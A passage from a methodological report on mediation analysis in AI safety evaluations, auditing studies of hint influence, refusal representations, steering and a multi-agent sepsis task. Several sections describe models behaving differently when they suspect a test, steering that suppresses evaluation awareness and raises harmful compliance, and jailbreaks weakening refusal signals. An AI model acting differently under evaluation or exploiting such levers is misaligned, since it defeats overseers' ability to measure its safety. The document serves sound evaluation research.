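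The saved reasoning may differ from the reasoning it replaces in length, tone and whether it mentions a possible test, as well as in recognition. Suppose the safety prompt also makes the model suspect a test, as in the earlier example where the true indirect effect through recognition was −6. If the reasoning also mentions that suspicion, the hybrid will average 41, and the evaluator will get −10, the combined effect of recognition and suspicion. To isolate recognition, the evaluator could edit only the sentences that identify the harm, and make edits of similar length elsewhere as a control. The evaluator also has to remove any decision to comply or refuse from the end of every version of the reasoning, or the reply may simply repeat it.

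### Parallel and crossover designs

Kosuke Imai, Dustin Tingley and Teppei Yamamoto analysed designs of this kind in 2013. In their *parallel design*, the researcher randomly divides the subjects between two experiments. One experiment randomises only the intervention and lets the mediator change in response, which gives the total effect. The other randomises both the intervention and the mediator, which gives the controlled direct effect. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

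An evaluator could set recognition with two standard passages of reasoning, one that identifies the harm and one that overlooks it. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect only if, for each request, the prompt has the same direct effect at every level of recognition. In the yes-or-no case, the prompt lowers the probability of a harmful reply by 0.1 when the model does not recognise the harm and by 0.2 when it does. Subtracting these effects from the total effect of −0.25 gives an indirect effect of −0.15 or −0.05, but the true values are −0.08 and −0.12. Without the assumption of a constant direct effect, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect.

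In the *crossover design*, each subject takes part twice. The researcher assigns the intervention at random and observes the mediator and the outcome, then switches the subject to the other condition and sets the mediator to the value just observed. The hybrid run uses this design. The design allows the intervention and the mediator to interact, but it assumes that nothing carries over from the first period to the second. That is doubtful for people, who remember the first period, but a model that keeps no memory between conversations starts each one from the same state.

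Both designs assume that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value arose. This is true if the mediator is the whole text, because a language model given identical text produces the same distribution of replies. The assumption is less certain if the mediator is a recognition score, because two passages that both score 3 may affect the reply differently. The evaluator should therefore use several passages at each score.

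Both designs also give the right answer in the earlier example where a treatment switches the mediator on in half the units and off in the other half. This is because they compare outcomes instead of multiplying the treatment's average effect on the mediator by the mediator's average effect on the outcome.

### Whether written reasoning carries the effect

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used hybrid runs to study how hints change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. A typical hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, which the researchers picked at random from the options the model had not chosen. They looked at chains of thought (the model's written reasoning) that did not mention the hint. To measure the natural direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning written without it. To measure the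 natural indirect effect, they left the hint out and inserted the reasoning written with it. The outcome was the probability the model gave to the hinted option.

With the professor hint, every 95% interval for the indirect effect excluded zero, across three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Which effect was larger varied with the model and the type of hint. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4B on two of the sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect was also generally larger when metadata in the prompt gave away the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model that reasons at length, reasoning written with the metadata hint in the prompt made the hinted answer *less* likely.

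Reasoning can therefore pass on an influence that it never mentions, so a recognition score based on explicit statements of harm may miss part of what the text does. However, the LLM judge that decided whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the chains probably did mention it. The models also sometimes stated an answer within their reasoning, and part of the indirect effect may come from repeating that answer.

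When someone edits a model's reasoning, the model often doesn't change its answer to match. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into a final answer. In one task, the model filled in a marking rubric for a chemistry answer and then added up the marks, so every edit to the rubric implied one correct new total. The researchers measured how often a model's answer agreed with its own structure, and how often it agreed both before and after an edit. The second rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on three of the four benchmarks.

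The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did worst on predicting the output of code. Its answers agreed with its own step-by-step trace of the code 74% of the time, but with the edited trace only 17%. The edited trace was wrong about the code, but the code was still in the prompt, so a capable model could work out the answer directly. On the chemistry task, where the model needed the rubric to work out the mark, the gap between the two agreement rates was only 6 to 13 points for the strongest models. Similarly, in a safety evaluation, inserted reasoning that overlooks a harm may have little influence if the harm is plain from the request.

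Somov and colleagues also found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The indirect effect could therefore depend on the direction in which reasoning is swapped, for reasons unrelated to the safety prompt. Some of the failures came from difficulty applying the rule, since most of the gap disappeared when an external tool computed the answer from the structure. The researchers turned off Qwen3's built-in reasoning, so models that reason at length may respond differently.

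An experimenter can also change the model's activations while leaving the text unchanged. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this method with editing the text. They used puzzles that required two to six lookups among made-up words, and the model stated the result of each lookup. They either replaced one stated result with another word, or kept the word and replaced its activations with those from a run in which the lookup had a different result. Each change implied a specific new answer. Qwen3-4B gave that answer after 88.2% of the text edits and 76.9% of the activation changes. It gave that answer only 11.3% of the time when they inserted the same activations at a random position.

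In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 67.6% for text and 54.8% for activations. The activation figure fell from 68% on puzzles with two lookups to 30% on puzzles with six, which suggests that more of the stated steps did not affect the answer on harder problems. In Qwen3-4B, the activation figure stayed between 75% and 79%.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often the answer depends on the stated steps. Changing activations may understate it, because the old word was still visible in the text and the researchers changed only one layer at a time. Even when they changed the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed to match in only 83% of cases. The text-editing figure is the relevant one for a hybrid run, because the mediator in that run is the text.

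### Mediators inside the network

Experiments on activations can also look for the parts of a network that produce harmful output. Ganguli and Moraffah, whose method of replacing activations came up earlier, define the indirect effect of a component as

IE = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P\*(harmful) − P(harmless)|

Each P is the model's probability distribution over the next token for either the harmful prompt or its harmless counterpart. The bars stand for the distance between two distributions. P\* is the distribution for the harmful prompt after the researchers replace the component's activations with those from the harmless run. A positive value means the replacement brought the output closer to the harmless run's output.

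In six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the final layer. The largest positive effects came from MLP blocks, which transform each token's representation separately. Most attention blocks, which move information between tokens, had little effect.

Ganguli and Moraffah interpret a positive effect as a contribution to harmful output. But a chat model often starts its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal and its reply to a harmless one with an answer, so a component that helps to produce the refusal would also have a positive effect. The layer results are puzzling too. If the two prompts have the same length and the researchers replace every hidden state in a layer, all later computation will match the harmless run, so every layer should have the maximum effect. They probably replaced less than they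 describe. They also infer that a sparse set of neurons controls the behaviour from the fact that small blocks of neurons had no significant effect individually, but that would also happen if the effect were spread across many neurons.

Topic can confound this kind of analysis when researchers compare different prompts. A component that responds to politics may look responsible for toxic replies because political prompts attract more of them. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, estimated indirect effects in two small models from their observed activations, weighting the data to balance topics. After this adjustment, responsibility for toxicity looked more evenly spread across the MLP blocks. These preliminary experiments used only three automatically formed topic clusters, and toxicity differed little between them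 (6.6% to 8.7% in one model, 4.8% to 5.9% in the other). Comparing pairs of nearly identical prompts reduces the problem because the topic stays roughly constant.

The evidence that models represent refusal separately from recognition of harm is more useful to safety evaluators. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at two points in the input. Activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and mainly by whether the model refused at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it.

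The researchers then tested this by shifting the models' activations. They gave the models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the activations in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests tended to change the answer from no to yes, while shifting them in the direction associated with refusal tended to leave it at no. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal.

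An evaluator who uses a probe to measure recognition should therefore take the reading at the end of the instruction. At the later position, the probe may be measuring the coming refusal, which is nearly the same thing as the outcome. Zhao and colleagues list Zheng and colleagues' study of safety prompts among those that used the later position. Its finding that the prompts did not improve recognition may partly reflect that choice.

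Experiments on components usually vary the wording of the request as X, rather than a safety prompt, so they answer a different question from a mediation analysis of a safety intervention. The researcher sets M directly, so a common cause can't produce a false b-path, but it is often unclear what the component represents. An effect through layer 20 counts as an effect through recognition only if separate evidence links the two. The effects of different layers also don't add up to the total, because layers work in sequence and the whole effect can pass through each one.

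An evaluator could combine the two approaches by switching the safety prompt on, resetting each request's harmfulness signal to its level without the prompt, and measuring how much of the safety gain remains. This would be a hybrid run with an internal mediator, and averaging the remaining gain over a sample of requests would estimate the direct effect.

### When the mediated part is unwelcome

A safety gain may not carry over to ordinary use if it comes from *evaluation awareness*, the model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the earlier example with suspicion as a second mediator, the rise in suspicion accounted for 3 of the safety prompt's 14 points. The table shows what would happen if the model had no suspicion in ordinary use.

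| Mean harmfulness (invented data) | In the test | With no suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt off | 45 | 51 |
| Safety prompt on | 31 | 40 |
| Effect of the prompt | −14 | −11 |

The prompt would keep most of its effect, but replies with the prompt on would be 9 points more harmful than in the test. Most of that difference arises because the test creates suspicion with or without the prompt. A mediation analysis of the prompt would not count that part.

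Evaluation awareness is difficult to measure because what probes detect hardly agrees with what models write. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. In every model, a probe at the best layer distinguished benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet an LLM judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the correlation between the probe's and the judge's scores never exceeded 0.19. For most of the models, a random direction correlated with the judge's scores as well as the probe did. Benchmark prompts also differ from users' prompts in style and subject, so the probe may partly be detecting those differences. Heidari and colleagues mention one case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often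 remarked that it was being tested.

Several groups have tried to set evaluation awareness by *steering*, which means shifting a model's internal activations, or the weights that produce them, along a direction associated with a property. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered three open models and measured how often the models carried out harmful requests, such as forging a transcript from a real university. The table gives the rates for requests that named real institutions.

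| Model | Unmodified | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 9% | 28% |

If awareness of a test restrained the models, suppressing it should have made them comply more. That happened only in Qwen3. The other two complied more when steering *increased* their awareness, perhaps because they treated the task as having no real consequences. Qwen3 also complied slightly more when its awareness increased, which is hard to explain if the steering changed only awareness. The steering also changed how often the models treated a request as hypothetical. The scoring was crude because any tool call with content counted as compliance, even if the model labelled the content fictional. On two other sets of requests, where an LLM judge scored compliance, Abdelnabi and Salem found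 no significant change.

Anthropic ran similar tests before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. According to the system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models), suppressing evaluation awareness sometimes made Sonnet 4.5 give more misaligned responses but had little effect on Opus 4.5. The two models mentioned being tested about equally often, so how often a model mentions a test doesn't reliably show how much its behaviour depends on believing it is in one. The b-path, from evaluation awareness to behaviour, differed between the models, unless the steering was less effective at changing awareness that Opus 4.5 did not put in writing.

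Researchers can check whether steering works by using a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints (annotations in Python code) when it was under evaluation. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue that it had learned to associate with tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the model produced a marker more often when a prompt presented the scenario as an evaluation. A system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero, and such statements had more influence than steering. Both studies used harmless behaviours as the outcome, so they don't show whether steering would also disrupt refusals.

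Some evidence suggests that steering is imprecise. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. If such different directions affect awareness similarly, an experimenter can't assume that a given direction affects only awareness.

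In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much else such an intervention changes. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model mentioned a test and the rest of its reasoning, then held those neurons at their average activity for the other sentences. Without the intervention, between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons cut that share to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell.

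Refusal rates fell even on questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, so the loss of such mentions could not have caused the drop on those questions. There, the largest version of the intervention lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the researchers held the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

To separate the possible routes, Feng and colleagues added a condition that suppressed the same neurons but preserved their contribution to the model's refusal signal. They used 440 questions, three times each, to compare this condition with the plain intervention and with ordinary runs.

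| Route from the intervention to fewer refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons' direct contribution to refusal changes | 48–57% |
| Unwritten awareness weakens, or something else inside the model changes | 39–47% |

The intervals for the written route included zero. That route's share is an average over all runs, including those that never mentioned a test, so the effect could be larger in runs that did. The figure for unwritten awareness is an upper limit, because other internal changes may account for some of it. The split may also depend on the order of the comparisons, since the researchers measured the direct contribution to refusal only with awareness suppressed. When they estimated the refusal signal from a single layer, the share for that route was 35% or 55%, depending on the number of neurons.

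Even with this uncertainty, the result gives evaluators reason not to attribute the whole effect of steering against evaluation awareness to the model's suspicion of a test. Suppose such steering makes a model's replies more harmful by 10 points. If it acts as the intervention on QwQ-32B did, about half of that increase comes from weakening refusal directly, and at most about 5 points of the model's apparent safety depended on its suspecting a test.

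## Auditing two published analyses

Few researchers set the mediator by experiment, so readers of a mediation analysis usually have to judge the claimed mechanism from the published details. They can start with AGReMA, a reporting guideline from medical research. Lee, Cashin and colleagues developed it by surveying 19 experts over three rounds, holding a consensus meeting and running a pilot test, and published it in *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (2021). It has 25 items for papers mainly about mediation and a nine-item short form for papers in which mediation is a secondary analysis.

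AGReMA covers what researchers should disclose. Lee, Cashin and colleagues state that it is not a tool for assessing bias, and *A New Tool for Reporting Mediation Analyses* (VanderWeele, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) presents it as an aid to reflection rather than a requirement. A paper can satisfy it by disclosing that the judge scoring the mediator knew the outcome, but this disclosure doesn't make the scores more trustworthy. The checks below therefore turn the AGReMA items into questions about quality. The check for overlap doesn't correspond to an AGReMA item, but it matters in model evaluations because researchers often calculate the mediator and the outcome from the same output.

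| Check | Question for a model evaluation | AGReMA items |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | What do the researchers compare, and on what scale? | 4, 9 |
| Assignment | What did they randomise, and which runs did they drop? | 6, 17 |
| Timing | Did the mediator take its value before the outcome? | 12 |
| Scoring | Did the judge of the mediator know the outcome or the arm? | 12 |
| Overlap | Is the mediator part of the outcome, or calculated from it? | None |
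| Units | Did they resample requests, runs or models, and how many were there? | 13 |
| Regression | Do they report both paths, and may the b-path differ between arms? | 14, 18 |
| Confounding | Do they defend the link from mediator to outcome and test how fragile it is? | 11, 15, 19 |
| Claim | Does the abstract claim more than the design allows? | 21 |

Many papers would do badly on the regression and confounding checks. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* found that most studies included a causal diagram but omitted possible confounders from it, and most reported no estimate of the b-path.

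Both analyses are from 2026. Calculations and criticisms not attributed to the researchers are this report's inferences from their published figures.

### Teams of agents building a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan and colleagues asked Claude models to write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients. The models had 400 labelled synthetic records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500.

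No program can meet both goals. The budget covers treatment for 14 patients in 100, so a program that stays within it catches at most half of the 28 cases. The safety score is the share of cases caught, so it partly measures which goal the agents put first.

The mediation analysis covers 1,054 runs by five models in six configurations. In the baseline team, a project manager divides the work into eight parts and hands each to a coder. The other configurations are:

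- a single agent
- a team with a group chat
- a team with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file
- a team whose manager first writes a safety document for everyone
- a team with both the lead and the document.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded three yes-or-no mediators: whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any discovered that the program was harming patients, and whether any attempted a fix. Using the difference method, the researchers regressed the safety score on configuration and model, then added the three mediators and took the fall in each configuration's coefficient as its indirect effect.

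| Compared with the baseline team | Total gain | Indirect effect | 95% interval | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.108 to 0.295 | 84% |
| Group chat | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.015 to 0.190 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 0.264 | 0.200 | 0.108 to 0.308 | 76% |
| Safety document | 0.152 | 0.009 | −0.060 to 0.069 | 6% |
| Lead and document | 0.318 | 0.198 | 0.114 to 0.304 | 62% |

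A safety lead therefore raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points, of which the analysis attributes 20 to testing, discovery and fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues interpret this as evidence of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent in a team keeps to its own part and nobody takes charge of the whole. They infer that the safety document instead works by making agents more cautious within their own parts.

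They repeated the analysis on 1,079 runs in which agents built a news recommender that picks 50 articles out of 90. The safety score is 1 minus the share of those 50 that are misinformation. Single agents scored 0.124 higher than baseline teams, but only 0.020 of that, or 16%, went through the three mediators. After correction for the five comparisons, no indirect effect had a p-value below 0.05. The smallest was 0.055, for both the single agent and the team with the lead and the document. The share mediated for the safety lead was 111%, which means little because its total gain was only 0.015.

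Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the indirect effects on this task are small, and that a lack of data doesn't explain the result. Baseline teams discovered harm in about 7% of recommender runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs, so there was less for the mediators to explain. The intervals support their argument. Even the upper end for the single agent, 0.044, is only about a third of the gap between single agents and teams, so something else must account for most of that gap.

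### What the sepsis analysis can support

The total effects are the strongest part of the study because the researchers assigned the configurations at random. However, they dropped runs that timed out or failed. If teams of nine time out more often than single agents, the remaining teams may not be typical.

The mediation result for the safety document is the best supported because it rests on the randomised a-path. The researchers found that the document did not change how often teams tested the program or discovered harm. There is less support for the explanation that the document makes agents more cautious, since none of the three mediators measures caution.

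The results for the lead and the single agent depend on the b-path, which could be biased by how the mediators were scored. The annotator received each run's final sensitivity, cost and rate of missed cases before it read the transcripts. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to limit this bias by requiring a verbatim quotation for every "yes" and telling the annotator not to reason backwards from the outcome. That should prevent it from inventing behaviour, but many quotations are ambiguous. If an agent rewrites a prompt after seeing poor results and does not say why, an annotator that knows the final program caught 95% of cases may call the change an attempted fix, while one that knows it caught 20% may not. This would exaggerate the b-path.

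The annotator was one of the five models under study, and it could also see how the agents were organised. In a separate task, writing consulting proposals, the researchers had a second judge score every proposal, and the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.95. They could check the annotations here in a similar way without new runs, using a judge from another developer and hiding the outcomes from it.

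Another feature of the scoring probably biases the results against the paper's conclusion. Each mediator counts as "yes" if *any* agent showed the behaviour, and a team has nine agents. If the annotator wrongly credited 2% of agents with testing, 2% of single-agent runs but 17% of team runs would contain such an error. Teams would then appear to test more than they do, and the difference from single agents would look too small.

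#### Why discovering harm goes with worse programs

The regression gives these coefficients for the mediators, with configuration and model held fixed.

| Behaviour by any agent | Change in safety score |
|---|---|
| Tested the complete program | +0.096 |
| Discovered harm | −0.176 |
| Attempted a fix | +0.358 |

If the second coefficient were causal, discovering missed sepsis cases would make a program miss more of them. More plausibly, agents discovered harm because the program was already bad. The annotator's instructions made this almost inevitable, since they gave a sensitivity well below about 80% as an example of a discovery. A team that tested a good program had no harm to discover. The program's quality at testing is therefore a mediator-outcome confounder, which the regression omits.

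This confounder can also make the indirect effect look too small. If a safety lead raises the rate of discovery by 30 percentage points, the regression subtracts 0.3 × 0.176, or about 0.05, from the lead's indirect effect, even though the true contribution of discovery is probably zero or positive.

Attempted fixes matter more to the result. When the researchers added the mediators one at a time, the safety lead's coefficient fell from 0.264 to 0.197 with testing, to 0.182 with discovery and to 0.064 with fixing. Fixing accounts for 59% of the indirect effect, although a different order could give a different split. An attempted fix requires a discovery by definition, so the coefficient of 0.358 for attempted fixes compares runs in which agents found harm and tried to fix it with runs in which they found harm and did not.

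Those runs may also differ in how much the agents cared about safety relative to cost. Agents that put patients first will try to fix a low sensitivity, and they will also make other choices that lead the program to treat more people. Their caution would therefore raise both the mediator and the outcome. There is reason to suspect this confounding, because in the researchers' own account of the safety document, caution raises the score without any change in testing or discovery.

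The published figures allow a rough sensitivity analysis. Adding the three mediators raised the share of variance explained from 21.0% to 35.9%, so they explain 19% of the variance that configuration and model leave unexplained. If we combine the mediators into a single score, weighted by their coefficients, an unmeasured confounder would have to explain enough of the remaining variance in both that score and safety for the two shares to multiply to about 0.19, for example 43% of each, to remove the indirect effects. That would take a fairly strong confounder, and caution alone may not be strong enough. But the calculation doesn't account for sampling error or for the annotator knowing the outcome.

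The mechanism may also be misnamed. A single agent has access to the whole program, while a coder in a team may finish before the other parts exist. Teams might therefore test less because of the order of the work, even if every agent felt responsible for the result. The three mediators would pick up this effect too.

#### Five models and thirty clusters

The share mediated varies widely between models. Separate regressions for each one give these results for the safety lead.

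| Model | Total gain | Indirect effect | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0.789 | 0.524 | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.376 | 0.413 | 110% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.231 | 0.132 | 57% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.159 | 0.237 | 149% |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.006 | 0.044 | Undefined |

The indirect effect ranges from 0.04 to 0.52 across models, so the pooled 0.200 describes none of them well. To compute the intervals in the pooled analysis, the researchers resampled 30 clusters, one for each combination of model and configuration. Each configuration has only five clusters, one per model, so about one resample in 40 will contain no clusters for at least one of the six configurations.

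The small-sample t interval for the five indirect effects in the table runs from 0.02 to 0.52, with a mean of 0.27. The published interval runs from 0.108 to 0.308. The means differ partly because the separate regressions let the effects of testing, discovery and fixing vary by model. The t interval for the total gain runs from −0.06 to 0.68, so even the benefit of a safety lead is uncertain for a model outside these five, which all come from one developer. The gains for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are large and based on about 30 runs per configuration, so a claim limited to those two models would be much better supported.

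The pooled regression also assumes that an attempted fix helps equally in every configuration. A safety lead is allowed to change any file, so its fixes may succeed more often than those of a coder assigned only one part. Adding interaction terms between the mediators and the configurations would test this assumption.

#### The claim and the experiment that would test it

In the main text, Srinivasan and colleagues call their results consistent with diffusion of responsibility as "a primary mechanism for the safety gap". In the appendix, they correctly say that the total effects are causal because they assigned configurations at random, but that the share attributed to testing, discovery and fixing is not, because they only observed those behaviours. An operator who read only the main text might replace the safety lead with an automatic test and expect to keep most of the gain, but the study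 has not shown that most of the gain would remain.

An experiment could settle the question by setting the mediators directly. Every run would start from a copy of the same workspace, containing a finished but faulty program, perhaps one that catches half of the cases, so the program's initial quality could not confound the comparison. In randomly chosen runs, a script would test the program and send the agents the number of missed cases. In the others, it would send a message of similar length about something harmless, such as running time. Independently randomizing whether the message names one agent to deal with the problem would separate two explanations. If teams fail because nobody looks, reporting the missed cases should close most of the gap even without naming an agent. If they look but leave the problem to someone else, the report should help only when it names an agent.

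If safety scores vary about as much as they did in the original study, with a standard deviation of 0.27, about 30 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 in one model. The researchers already have data for a weaker test. They ran two versions of a prompt that makes coders responsible for safety. Both tell the coders to test the whole system on real data, and one also gives the exact command. Since the versions differ in little else, comparing them would show whether more testing increases safety.

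### Steering a model's confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether models use their own confidence to decide when not to answer. In the experiment with a mediation analysis, they gave Gemma 3 27B a set of 500 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain.

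The researchers used steering as the intervention. They took 50 questions from a separate set, all of which the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the difference between its average activations on the two groups. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, at strengths from −2 to 2. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence.

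The outcome here is abstention, not harm. Steering towards high confidence made the model answer more questions, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two steering extremes. Right answers rose from 20% to 50% of all questions, and wrong answers rose from 14% to 43%. Whether that is safer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Kumaran and colleagues proposed two mediators. The first is a shift in confidence:

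M₁ = change in the highest answer probability − change in the abstention probability

Both changes are relative to the same question without steering. The second mediator, M₂, is the policy shift, or the change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. The researchers calculated it by fitting curves relating confidence to abstention with and without steering, then taking the difference between them. A logistic regression of abstention on steering and both mediators gave the following effects, in log-odds per unit of steering.

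| Route | Effect | 95% interval | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the confidence shift | −0.55 | −0.65 to −0.47 | 67.1% |
| Through the policy shift | −0.22 | −0.24 to −0.19 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | Not given | Not given |
| Total | −0.82 | −0.89 to −0.67 | |

They conclude that steering works mainly by redistributing confidence from abstention to the answers and leaves the policy largely unchanged.

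### What the steering analysis can support

Several parts of the design are good. The researchers took the steering direction from questions outside the 500. They compared each question with itself, which removes stable differences between questions from the mediators. Their bootstrap resampled questions and kept each question's steering conditions together. They also recognised that easy questions might respond more strongly to steering and prompt fewer abstentions for other reasons. When they adjusted for difficulty, the share through confidence was 71.0%, or 70.5% with a measure of difficulty based on Gemma's own answers.

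The total effect is causal because the researchers set the steering. It also agrees with the raw percentages. The abstention rate falls from 66.5% to 7.0% over four units of steering. In log-odds, this is a fall from 0.69 to −2.59, a change of 3.27, or 0.82 per unit.

The division of that total is less sound. The three parts add up to −1.09, not −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and attribute it to the logit link (the non-collapsibility described earlier), but say that the relative contributions remain interpretable. The published shares make that doubtful. The direct effect, −0.32, is 39% of the total effect of −0.82, but the paper attributes 93.3% of the total to the two indirect routes, which seems to leave only about 7% for the direct effect. As shares of the sum of the parts, the confidence shift accounts for 50%, the policy shift for 20% and the direct effect for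 29%. Converting the fitted model's predictions into percentage points of abstention would avoid the problem.

#### A mediator that contains the outcome

A change of scale would not repair the first mediator, because M₁ includes the probability of abstaining. With Gemma, the researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable option. Their calibration of the probabilities does not change which option ranks first. So, apart from details such as alternative tokens for the same digit, the model abstains exactly when the abstention probability is higher than the probability of its best answer. If the margin is the best answer's probability minus the abstention probability, then

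the model abstains when baseline margin + M₁ < 0

M₁ is the change in the quantity that decides the outcome, which is the margin between the probabilities of the best answer and abstention. Before steering, these probabilities averaged 0.37 and 0.25, a margin of 0.12. Each unit of steering moved the margin by 0.11, so the strongest steering towards low confidence lowered it by about 0.22, to −0.10. Abstention was then more probable on average than the best answer, and the model abstained on two-thirds of the questions.

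Any intervention that changes abstention has to change this margin. Suppose a steering direction had nothing to do with confidence and only made the model less likely to write the digit 5. The abstention probability would fall, the answer probabilities would rise to fill the gap, and the estimated indirect effect through "confidence" would be large. If the regression also included each question's baseline margin, M₁ would explain nearly all of the effect of any steering direction. The direct effect of −0.32 may exist only because the regression omits the baseline margin.

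Elsewhere in the paper, Kumaran and colleagues guarded against this by first measuring confidence in a run with no option to abstain, so the decision to abstain could not affect it. In a later experiment, they told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated level of confidence and found that its confidence scores in those runs already reflected the instruction. They called such scores "post-decisional". M₁ also comes from runs where the model could abstain, so the same objection applies.

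The steering direction has a related weakness. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the margin between the best answer and abstention. The average abstention probability was 0.27 in the low-confidence group and 0.12 in the high-confidence group. The direction may therefore represent willingness to abstain as well as confidence.

#### A mediator fitted to the outcome

The policy shift, M₂, is circular in a different way. The researchers fitted its two curves to the model's abstentions, then used the difference between the curves to predict the same abstentions. The average prediction of a logistic curve with an intercept equals the average of the data it was fitted to, so M₂ averaged over the steered runs equals their actual abstention rate minus the rate that the unsteered curve predicts from their confidence. This is the part of the change in abstention that confidence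 doesn't predict, which would normally belong to the direct effect.

The size of the coefficients also suggests that M₂ does not measure what its name implies. Each unit of steering changed M₂ by −0.0038, or about 1.5 percentage points over the whole steering range, while abstention changed by 59.5 points. This fits the paper's conclusion that the policy hardly moved, but not the 26.2% share it attributes to policy. The share is large because the b-path is 56.6. At that size, starting from 28.2% abstention, a policy shift of one percentage point is associated with a rise in abstention of nearly 13 points. M₂ is probably a proxy for something else, such as a nonlinear effect of confidence that the regression would otherwise miss.

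The interval for this route is narrow, from −0.24 to −0.19. The published bootstrap steps include re-estimating the paths in each resample but not refitting the two curves. If the researchers kept the curves fixed, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting them.

#### The assumption that needs defending

Kumaran and colleagues say that a causal interpretation assumes no unmeasured confounding between steering and abstention. They controlled the steering, so that link is safe, but the link between confidence and abstention can still be confounded. Comparing each question with itself only partly prevents this, because they subtracted the baseline from the mediators but not from the outcome. Each question's baseline tendency to produce abstention therefore remains in the regression, except for whatever the adjustment for difficulty removes.

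They also assume that the shift in confidence comes before abstention. But in this analysis, both come from the same next-token probabilities, so neither happens first.

The paper contains better evidence about confidence than its mediation analysis provides. In GPT-4o, confidence measured without an option to abstain predicted abstention when the option was later available. When confidence was 0.1 higher, abstention was about 12 percentage points lower, and this association was about ten times as large as that for question difficulty or any other predictor tested. This measure of confidence passes the checks for timing and overlap. The evidence is observational, though, so something else about the questions could affect both confidence and abstention.

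A better experiment would start with a steering direction taken from runs without an option to abstain, and would give abstention a randomly chosen number for each question instead of always 5. The researchers would then steer the model at layer 31, where they found the largest effect, and reset its internal confidence at a later layer to the value it had without steering. This is a hybrid run with an internal mediator. If steering changes abstention through confidence, abstention should return to about 28% after the reset. If it stays near 66.5% or 7.0%, steering works mainly through something else. Resetting a random direction of the same size would show how much the procedure itself disturbs the model.

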